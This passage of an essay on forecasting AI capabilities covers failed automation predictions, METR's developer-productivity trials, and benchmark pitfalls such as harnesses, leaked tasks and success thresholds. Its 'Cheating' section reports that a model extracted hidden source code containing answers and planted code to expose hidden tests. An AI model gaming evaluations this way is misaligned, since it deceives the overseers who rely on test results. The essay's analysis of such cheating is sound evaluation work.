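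Hinton wrongly assumed that AI able to read medical images could do a radiologist's whole job. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The investor Vinod Khosla had made a broader prediction in 2012, that technology would replace 80% of what doctors do within a decade. According to the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions, the number of physicians grew instead.

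### Driverless cars

Driving looked easier to automate, since a car that can drive does nearly all of a taxi driver's job. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who led Google's driverless-car project, said his team was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence at 16. By 2020 the project had become a company called Waymo, and it offered driverless rides only in parts of Phoenix.

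In 2010, National Review reported a $500 bet between two journalists over self-driving cars. Ryan Avent believed that his infant daughter would never have to learn to drive, because the cars would be ready before her 16th birthday in 2026. Timothy Lee doubted that consumers would be able to get them before the 2030s. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that he won the bet when it came due in March 2026.

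Lee had relied mainly on law and politics. He expected crash victims to sue manufacturers for large sums even if the cars were safer than human drivers, and regulators to fear a death they had permitted more than the deaths they had failed to prevent. His win doesn't show that these were the main causes of the delay. Arizona and California allowed driverless services years before the deadline, and Waymo accepted the legal risk of running them. Much of the time went into engineering. Test cars coped with ordinary traffic long before they could handle roadworks, emergency vehicles and other rare situations well enough to go without a safety driver. For Avent to win the bet, both the engineering and the law had to move quickly.

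The service has since grown to more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, according to Waymo in February 2026. Adults in those areas can now make many trips without a driving licence, but most Americans live elsewhere. Anyone who concluded from the missed 2020 deadlines that driverless taxis would stay a curiosity was wrong within five years.

The next well-known deadline is much stricter. In *The 2030 Self-Driving Car Bet*, a post on the blog codinghorror, the programmer Jeff Atwood announced a $10,000 charity bet with another programmer, John Carmack. Carmack wins if "level 5" cars are commercially available for passengers in major cities by 1 January 2030. Level 5 is an industry standard under which cars do all the driving in all conditions, with exceptions for natural disasters and emergencies. Waymo's cars drive only within mapped service areas, so Carmack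 could lose even if Waymo operates in every large American city by 2030.

### Frey and Osborne's 47%

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. They wrote that these occupations were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would actually be automated. Many people still took the estimate to mean that about half of all jobs would disappear.

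In "The Future of Employment" (2013), Frey and Osborne began with 70 occupations, which they and a group of machine-learning researchers labelled as automatable or not. They then fitted a statistical model relating these labels to nine features of the work, such as how much it required originality, persuasion or manual dexterity, and used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They classed occupations with a probability above 70% as high-risk, and these employed 47% of American workers.

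American payroll employment grew from about 136 million in 2013 to almost 160 million in 2025. This refutes the popular version of the forecast, which failed because readers assumed that jobs that could be automated would be. The growth doesn't refute the original forecast, which didn't estimate how many jobs would be lost and covers two decades ending in 2033.

The original estimate classified whole occupations, although people with the same job title do different tasks. When Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) allowed for those differences in a study for the OECD, the share of American jobs at high risk fell to 9%. Parts of the original ranking of occupations also look wrong now. Frey and Osborne gave taxi drivers an 89% probability of being automatable, but gave writers and software application developers only about 4% each. Generative AI has been most useful for writing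 and programming, where they expected machines to have the most trouble.

### AI-written code

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it within twelve. He added that programmers would still have to specify what they wanted and make the main design decisions. AI Forecast Ledger lists the 90% forecast as missed, but Amodei said in October 2025 that it had come true on many teams at Anthropic.

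The two verdicts apply to different bodies of code. Amodei did not limit his forecast to his own company, and most listeners would have taken it to cover code in general. The forecast almost certainly failed on that reading. METR (2026) mentioned in February that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, wrote about 4% of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. The figure understates AI's total share because it omits other AI tools and AI-written code that developers committed under their own names, but those omissions would have to be enormous to bring the total to 90%.

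Even if people agreed on the percentage of code written by AI, it would be a poor measure of automation. IT Brew describes a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that work alongside a developer increased the lines of code by 741% and the number of proposed changes by 65%, but software releases rose by only 20%. If the developers had kept writing as many lines themselves as before, AI would have written 88% of the code (7.41 of every 8.41 lines), close to Amodei's 90%. Software releases or hours of human work saved would therefore be better measures for forecasting the automation of programming.

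### METR's trial of experienced developers

The forecasts discussed so far came from individuals and were checked against whatever figures were available. A METR trial offers a cleaner test, because it collected forecasts of AI's effect on real work and then measured that effect by experiment. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who contribute to large open-source projects. The developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards.

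Each developer listed real bugs to fix and features to add, with a limit of about two hours per task. The developer forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether generative AI was allowed. When it was, developers could use any AI tools they liked, or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Between February and June 2025, they completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, earning $150 an hour. The times they reported included any corrections that the project's reviewers asked for.

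The researchers also described the study to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The last column of the table applies each estimate to a task that takes 100 minutes without AI.

| Estimate | Change in time when AI is allowed | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 |
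| Developers' forecast | −24% | 76 |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 |
| Measured effect | +19% | 119 |

AI slowed the developers down, but they finished the study believing it had sped them up. The confidence interval for the slowdown, from 2% to 39%, is wide but excludes any time savings. Simply comparing average times would have given a slowdown of 34%, but the researchers adjusted for task difficulty because the tasks that allowed AI happened to look slightly harder in the developers' own forecasts.

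The developers judged fairly well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times on tasks with AI and 0.59 on tasks without it, so their large error was in how much they expected AI to help. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

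Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the size of the projects and the developers' deep familiarity with them. They warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI may well save time. In a post about how it communicates its findings, METR (2025) said it considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

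### What the follow-up changes

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. It collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. METR estimates that AI cut completion times by 18% for the ten returning developers (with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for the 47 new ones (from 15% less to 9% more).

Both intervals include zero, and METR regards the data as unreliable. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and AI would halve the time for two of them and make no difference to the rest. If the developer withholds those two, the experiment will show no effect, although AI would have saved one hour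 in ten. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Some developers also worked on other tasks while an agent was running, which made their times hard to record.

METR therefore thinks the true saving was probably larger than measured. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and gets about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers. Its author chose assumptions that favour large effects and does not offer 20% as a best guess. METR (2026) concluded in its progress report for February that the newer models cause "material acceleration" but that this kind of trial can no longer measure how much.

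The 19% slowdown therefore applies to early-2025 tools and should not serve as an estimate for today's. The gap between the developers' beliefs and METR's measurements is harder to dismiss, because nothing in the follow-up shows that people have become better at judging AI's effect on their own work. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents estimated that the value of their work had risen by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and judged that both had overstated the gain.

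To avoid the selection problem, METR has since tried giving everyone the same task. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), it randomly assigned each participant one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that users of Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. No group worked without AI, so the pilot measured only the difference between the two models, not AI's total effect.

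### How representative the failures are

People remember Hinton's remark because it failed. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions marks every forecast it has closed as falsified and has no category for those that came true, so its failure rate can only be 100%. It also adds deadlines to forecasts that had none. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, "either now or in the near future". The archive set a deadline of 2021 for this forecast and marked it falsified.

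Some forecasts of automation came true much later than predicted. In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but Deep Blue did not beat the champion until 1997, 29 years after that deadline. A forecast that comes true three decades late is a bad forecast for a plan that covers the next five years. Still, it would have been a mistake to conclude in 1968, when the deadline passed, that computers would never play chess that well.

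On some measures, AI's effects have arrived faster than expected. AI companies' revenue exceeded the 2025 survey's median forecast. A more recent example is the acceleration of AI research. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

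The estimate of a doubling is sensitive to method. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Faster progress on well-defined tasks does not necessarily mean that AI is taking over the researchers' jobs. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses OpenAI's internal data to argue that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than the *AI 2027* scenario or METR's trend implied.

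Use of AI inside OpenAI has grown quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62% more than in September. OpenAI still describes people as central to its research, so forecasts of slow adoption there and forecasts that its researchers would be replaced by now would both have been wrong.

### From demonstration to routine use

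The time between a convincing demonstration and routine use has varied widely. Driverless cars completed a mock urban course in a US military competition in 2007. The public could first hail a driverless car in 2020, in Phoenix, and by early 2026 the service had reached only six metropolitan areas. In radiology, Stanford researchers claimed in 2017 that their software detected pneumonia on chest X-rays as well as radiologists did. In 2024, about half of the European radiologists surveyed used AI of some kind, always as an aid to their own work.

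Software developers have adopted AI tools much faster. Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, and about a year later half of the respondents to METR's survey used it regularly. The respondents were not typical, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied and others came from its staff's own networks. But no comparable share of drivers or radiologists changed tools within a year. A developer can try a coding agent without anyone's permission, check its work and discard it if it is bad, whereas a driverless car has to be safe before it carries any passengers.

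These cases are too few and too famous to yield an average lag between demonstration and use, but they support different starting estimates for different kinds of work. Where mistakes can injure people and a regulator must approve the system, a forecaster who has seen only a demonstration should expect unsupervised use to take more than five years. A shorter forecast should rest on specific evidence, such as a service already running in one city. Where a person can easily check the output, widespread use may take only a year or two. This shorter lag applies only to use with human review, since radiologists still sign the reports and developers still review the code.

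## Checking a claim about what a system can do today

Several of the forecasts above went wrong because they started from an outdated or mistaken figure for current capabilities. This mistake is easy to make with AI scores, which depend on more than the model. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) treats a benchmark result as depending on the model, the version of the test, the prompting or agent software, the computing budget, the scoring procedure and the date. Changing any of the other factors can change the score even if the model stays the same. A forecaster therefore has to check these details before using any result, whether a success or a failure, as a starting value.

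### Who measured it, and with what interest

Developers benefit from high scores for their models and from explanations that excuse low ones. Their employees may also guess badly. In informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR regarded these estimates as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into them and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, METR found that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

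Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it covered models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic's formal measurement was close to METR's, but Anthropic staff's impressions were several times higher. A forecaster should therefore ask how a developer got a number before discounting it.

Outside evaluators also depend on developers for access. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR (2026) writes that the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information. A result that anyone can reproduce deserves more weight than one that only the developer and its chosen evaluator have seen.

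### Harness and budget

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Elicitation is the effort to get a system's best performance in a test, and it includes the harness, the prompts and the computing budget.

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 shows how much a harness can matter. It consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions the system needs with a human baseline. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model under two harnesses and several levels of reasoning effort:

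| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and keeps only what the model writes in its notes. The Provider Adapter also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with no reasoning effort than on the Standard harness at maximum effort. The highest-scoring Standard run was also the cheapest.

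Both results are valid starting values, but for different forecasts. A forecast of what users could get out of Astra in September 2026 should start near 99.9%, while comparing companies or tracking progress since earlier models requires scores from the same harness. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own coverage did this. On the Standard harness, Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol was 55 points instead of 92.

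Collections of scores can contain the same mismatch without anyone noticing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores into one capability scale and notes that the scores from outside sources generally come from different harnesses for different models.

### The success rate, and the dispute over 50%

Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes was the longest METR had recorded at the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as for older models. The fitted curve through those two values implies success on about 71% of one-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. A reporter could have described the same test as a record by citing the 50% horizon, or as no progress by citing the 80% horizon.

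In May 2026, METR reported a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and many commentators were alarmed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that 50% is a low and arbitrary bar. He argued that unreliability has been the main problem with generative AI and that a graph requiring only 50% success does not address it. He also disagreed with people who thought Mythos had "broken" the graph by solving almost everything in METR's test. He said the test still had plenty of headroom at 80% success and more at 95%, and that without data at 95% or 99% nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising.

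METR agrees that a 50% horizon does not show which tasks people can safely delegate. It uses 50% for measurement reasons. If 2% of the tasks in a test are faulty, even a perfect system scores 98%, and METR points out that every model's estimated 99% horizon would then be zero. Extending the fitted curve for Opus 4.5 gives a 98% horizon of about 22 seconds, but that number comes almost entirely from the curve's assumed shape. Marcus's 95% bar would have the same problem to a lesser degree, so METR could not simply switch to it with its present tasks.

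The choice of success threshold matters less for measuring a trend. The 50% and 80% horizons double at the same rate as long as success falls equally steeply with task length across models, and METR reports that the two trends are very similar. Individual models can depart from this pattern. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon was almost 11 times its 80% horizon, compared with four to six times for the models in Kwa and colleagues' study.

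Marcus is therefore right about the starting level, but his objection does not undermine the 50% trend. A forecaster can take the speed of improvement from the 50% horizon and the starting level from the horizon at whatever success rate the forecast requires. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about 3.4 doublings longer than its 80% horizon. At METR's long-run rate of one doubling every six to seven months, systems would take another 20 to 24 months to reach an 80% success rate on tasks of the length that Opus 4.5 completed 50% of the time.

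### Leaked and broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, and a repair counts as correct if it passes a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, mostly tests that reject correct repairs. In one problem, the tests require a particular function name that the instructions never mention.

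That makes about 82 faulty problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A system that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score 84%. This is below the median forecast of 88% in AI Digest's survey, so faulty problems are a more plausible reason for the shortfall than Epoch AI thought at the time.

Leaks, by contrast, raise scores. The problems and their solutions are public, so developers' training data can easily include them. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three other models about the benchmark, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, all three reproduced parts of some problems or their official solutions word for word. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the instructions alone. OpenAI does not estimate how many points the leaks added, and they may have helped some models more than others. Ho and colleagues had already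 found that predictions of time horizons based on SWE-bench Verified were worse than assuming the average for every model.

The best pass rate on the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI recommended it in February 2026 as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but later audited it also and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, or 27.4%. Software engineers who examined the same suspect tasks found 249 broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks.

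Even the lower count of broken tasks makes the score of 80.3% hard to interpret. That score means 587 passes, but the count leaves only 531 sound tasks, so at least 56 passes came on broken ones. Some of those may reflect lucky guesses or leaked solutions, and others may reflect tests too lax to catch an incomplete repair. Depending on how many broken tasks the best system passed, its success rate on the sound ones could be anywhere from 73% to 100%, and a forecaster should use that whole range.

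The two audits also show that a search for faults can miss some kinds of fault. For SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI examined only problems that o3 often failed, a method that suits finding overly strict tests but could easily miss lenient ones. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro, engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks.

### Cheating

A system can also pass a test by exploiting the test. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with its usual agent harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

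METR calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success is wrong for a forecast of useful work, because an employer who asked for a working program would not get one. Discarding the attempts removes all the data on several of the longest tasks. Counting them as failures may be too harsh, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it had not found a shortcut. METR also notes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat.

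The best starting value is still 11.3 hours. From other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR also judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. That judgment would be hard to reconcile with 270 hours.

### Intervals near the ceiling

The upper limits in that table are so high partly because only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, as The Decoder notes. When a system passes most of the hardest tasks, the test can show that its horizon is at least a certain length, but not how long it is.

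The same thing had happened with Claude Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Many readers took the high central estimate as a sign that progress was speeding up, but the interval was too wide to tell whether it was.

On an ordinary benchmark, scores bunch together near the maximum. About 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, according to Lee, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024. A forecaster who saw only those scores might conclude that progress had stopped. When a model scores near the top of either kind of test, the forecaster should treat the result as a lower limit on the model's ability and look for a harder test.

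### The human comparison group

Whether a system has matched or beaten humans depends on which humans it is compared with. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public without selecting them for skill at puzzles. It set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed that level. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels.

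The baseline for each level excludes people who gave up on it, so it is harder to match than an average person's performance. ARC Prize says humans can solve all of the games, but OpenAI estimates from the game records that the average tester would have scored 48%. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but its estimate is consistent with how ARC Prize calculated the baseline, and "humans score 100%" would poorly describe a typical player.

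METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. Including them would lengthen these estimates and therefore the AI systems' horizons, but measuring against in-house experts instead of capable newcomers would shorten the horizons.

### Claims that a system cannot do something

A system has a capability if it succeeds under some practical set-up. One failure rules out only the set-up the tester used, so a claim that a system cannot do something needs at least as much scrutiny as a claim that it can.

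GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the part of ARC-AGI-3 that ARC Prize uses for its rankings. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports what the company found when it examined the failed games. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the earliest moves. OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and the history condensed, two settings it uses in its own products. The score on those games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced one-sixth as much output.

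OpenAI ran this test on its own model and had an incentive to get a higher score. However, ARC Prize's later results for Astra support OpenAI's explanation, because the same two features also raised Astra's score. A forecaster who took 7.8% as the limit of what Sol could do would have blamed the model for a memory problem in the harness. But Sol still scored far below 100% with the better harness, so poor elicitation explained only part of its failure.

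METR's procedure is an example of a serious attempt at elicitation. Its staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks, choose a harness that suits it and fix failures unrelated to ability. They then run the model on a separate set of test tasks and check whether it had a large enough computing budget. A reported failure without comparable work is weak evidence of inability. The tester should also confirm that someone can solve the task and that the model did not simply refuse it for safety reasons. If the model still fails after these checks, the forecaster can ask whether the limitation will last.

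### How many trials a reliability claim needs

One genuine success proves that a system can do a task, but shows little about how often it will. A system that succeeds 1% of the time has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts, and a company might publish only a successful one. One correct proof is enough to settle an unsolved mathematics problem, but someone who wants a system to process invoices needs to know its failure rate.

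If a system's true failure rate is f, the chance that it completes n independent trials without a failure is (1 − f)ⁿ. After such a run, the upper 95% bound on f is the value at which this chance falls to 5%. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is close to −f, so the bound is roughly 3/n.

| Trials without a failure | Upper 95% bound on the failure rate | 3/n |
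|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 50% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 150 | 2.0% | 2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

METR runs each task six times, and six successes are compatible with a failure rate of 39% on that task. To support a claim of 98% reliability, a system needs about 150 trials without a failure, or about 240 with one failure. The trials also have to be independent and representative of the intended work. Running one invoice through a system 150 times gives little information about its reliability on invoices in another format.

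The rule works for failures too. If a system fails n independent trials in a row, its success rate could still be as high as about 3/n. For example, METR's staff found that none of the AI-designed tests they reviewed in its November update was useful. If they had reviewed 20 tests, that result would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 15%.

### The August 2026 audit

Costa examined the public evidence behind AI forecasts as it stood on 12 August 2026. He had planned to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the data could not support the analysis. His sample contains 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark versions and 144 dated events such as model releases, test results and corrections. He identified three bottlenecks.

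The data on computing power and capability rarely cover the same systems. Only seven of the 62 systems had both an estimate of the computing power used to train them and a METR 50% horizon. Developers of closed models, which outsiders can use but not download, often keep secret how much computing power they used for training, and Costa found no estimate for any closed model from 2026 in his sample. None of the 35 downloadable models had a METR horizon.

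New versions of a test may also use a different scale. For seven systems that METR measured with both its original and enlarged task sets, a doubling on the old scale corresponded to an increase of about 2.3 times on the new one, with a 95% confidence interval from just over 2 to 2.6. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference between two versions would take roughly 23 to 31 systems tested on both. His two comparisons had only seven and six.

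Finally, 52 of the 71 quantitative results (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme. These results share tasks, scoring methods and assumptions, so an error in what they share could affect all 52.

The bottlenecks affect some forecasts more than others. As Costa acknowledges, the missing data on computing power matter most to forecasters who predict capability from computing power, and much less to those who extrapolate over time. The change of scale might distort the recent trend more than the long-run one. METR (2026) found the same long-run doubling time of 196 days with both sets of tasks, although the two calculations share their three oldest models, which makes agreement more likely. The reliance on METR is harder to work around, because five charts built on its measurements provide little more evidence than one.

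Costa's own evidence is limited because his paper is a single-author preprint and he chose the systems by hand, so his percentages describe that sample, not all AI research. He does not conclude that forecasting is impossible, but he asks forecasters to publish the exact target, the version of the test and how it connects to earlier versions, the system's harness and budget, the data behind the trend, how far the sources depend on one another, and a plan for testing the method on past data. Without these details, he argues, a narrow interval around a date may leave out most of the uncertainty.

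### A checklist for the starting value

1. Record the exact model, test version, harness, budget, success rate and date, along with who ran the test and who could veto publication.
2. Choose the result whose harness and success rate match the forecast question. If the question concerns 80% success, do not start from a 50% figure.
3. Look for audits of the test. If some tasks are broken or leaked, calculate the lowest and highest success rates on the sound tasks.
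4. Count cheating as failure, and note how much the result changes under other rules.
5. Treat a score near the top of the test as a lower limit. Do the same with a low score if the tester made little effort at elicitation.
6. For a claim of reliability, count the independent trials and apply the 3/n rule. For a claim about human performance, find out who the humans were.
7. Use the remaining central figure as the starting value. For its uncertainty, begin with the published interval and widen it to include the plausible results from steps 3 to 5. For GPT-5.6 Sol on METR's software tasks, the starting value is about 11 hours at 50% success, with a range of at least 5 to 40 hours and a poorly known upper end.

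## Deciding which present limitations will last

A failure that passes the checks in the previous section is a real limitation, but it may still disappear within months. The severity of a failure is a poor guide to how long it will last. A model that fails a task every time because its harness deletes its notes may succeed next week if someone fixes the harness. Another model may process nine in ten invoices correctly and not improve for years, because the tenth depends on an agreement that nobody wrote down. The forecaster therefore needs to know what causes the failure.

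### Sorting limitations by cause

| Cause | Example | What would remove the limitation | Likely pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little scale or training | An early language model loses the thread of a long story | A larger or better-trained model | Months, with each new generation |
| Poor tools or elicitation | GPT-5.6 Sol has to work out an ARC-AGI-3 game again after every move | A better harness or a larger budget | Days to months, with the same model |
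| A training method that needs checkable answers | A model designs an experiment that runs but answers no useful question | A way to reward good judgement during training | Uncertain, probably slower than for checkable work |
| A proposed flaw of the architecture | A model keeps nothing from one job to the next | A new design, or a way around the flaw | Unpredictable |
| A constraint outside the system | A driverless taxi lacks a permit, or a clinic's records exist only on paper | A new law, or someone to collect the data | Largely independent of progress in AI |

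A limitation can disappear while its causes remain, so a forecaster who identifies the cause correctly can still be wrong to expect the limitation to last. For example, language models used to miscount the letters in "strawberry". They process text in chunks called tokens, which usually contain several letters, so they don't have direct access to a word's spelling. The failure therefore looked like a flaw of the architecture. Newer models still use tokens, but they spell the word out before counting, or write a short program to count the letters.

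The most direct way to find the cause of a failure is to change one thing and run the test again. If a larger model from the same family fails less often, scale was part of the problem. If the same model succeeds once it is given a missing document, the problem was missing information. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* describes such a comparison on ShellBench, a November 2026 benchmark in which agents handle personal errands among emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% in one software harness and 38.1% in another, so changing only the software made a difference of about 18 points. Other failures look less like a software problem, such as overlooking the need to collect a child from school, which agents did in 79.5% of cases.

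### The case for weighting limitations heavily

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s until his death in 2017, argued in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012) that researchers kept mistaking an early success for the first step on a continuous path to human intelligence. On that assumption, any improvement counts as progress towards the goal. Dreyfus cited his brother Stuart, an engineer, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a moon landing. The monkey did get higher, but improvements in climbing do not lead to a rocket.

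Dreyfus expected this approach to stall once programs had to work out for themselves which facts mattered. Early programs worked in tiny artificial worlds, where the programmer had already decided this. In ordinary life almost any fact might matter, and a program with more facts has more to search through before it finds the relevant ones. He thought people avoid this problem because their bodies, skills and concerns already make some things stand out.

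Dreyfus was right about the programs he criticised. Language models, however, can often pick the relevant facts out of hundreds of pages, and their developers achieved this by training neural networks on huge amounts of text instead of writing rules. This fits his argument that writing rules would not produce that ability. But a capability forecast covers whatever methods developers adopt before the deadline, so the failure of one method does not rule the capability out.

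The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell described four fallacies in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). Like Dreyfus, she rejected the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. She also warned against assuming that tasks are as easy or hard for machines as they are for people. A toddler can cross a cluttered room and guess what another person wants, but both have been much harder to program than chess.

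Another of Mitchell's fallacies is reading too much into the names researchers give programs and tests, such as "reading comprehension". The computer scientist Drew McDermott called such names wishful mnemonics. A high score on a reading comprehension test may show only that the system can find the right phrase in a paragraph. The last fallacy is assuming that intelligence can be separated from a person's body, emotions and social life, which Mitchell doubted. If it can't, a disembodied system will still lack part of intelligence however much computing power it is given.

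Mitchell's argument explains why people misjudge machines, but not which tasks machines will keep failing. Her point about easy and hard tasks can even be a reason to expect some capabilities sooner. If people judge difficulty badly, machines may learn early to do a task that seems to need deep human understanding, as they did with writing and programming.

#### Marcus on reliability

Marcus's argument is easier to test because he gives numbers. His objection to the 50% success rate, discussed in the previous section, is part of a claim about the technology. In his May 2026 post, he attributed much of the recent progress to symbolic tools, such as programs that run code or verify answers, rather than to larger language models. Those tools work best in coding and mathematics, where a formal procedure can check the result. He therefore expected weaker progress on less formal problems, and suggested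 that current methods might never fix some failures, such as made-up facts.

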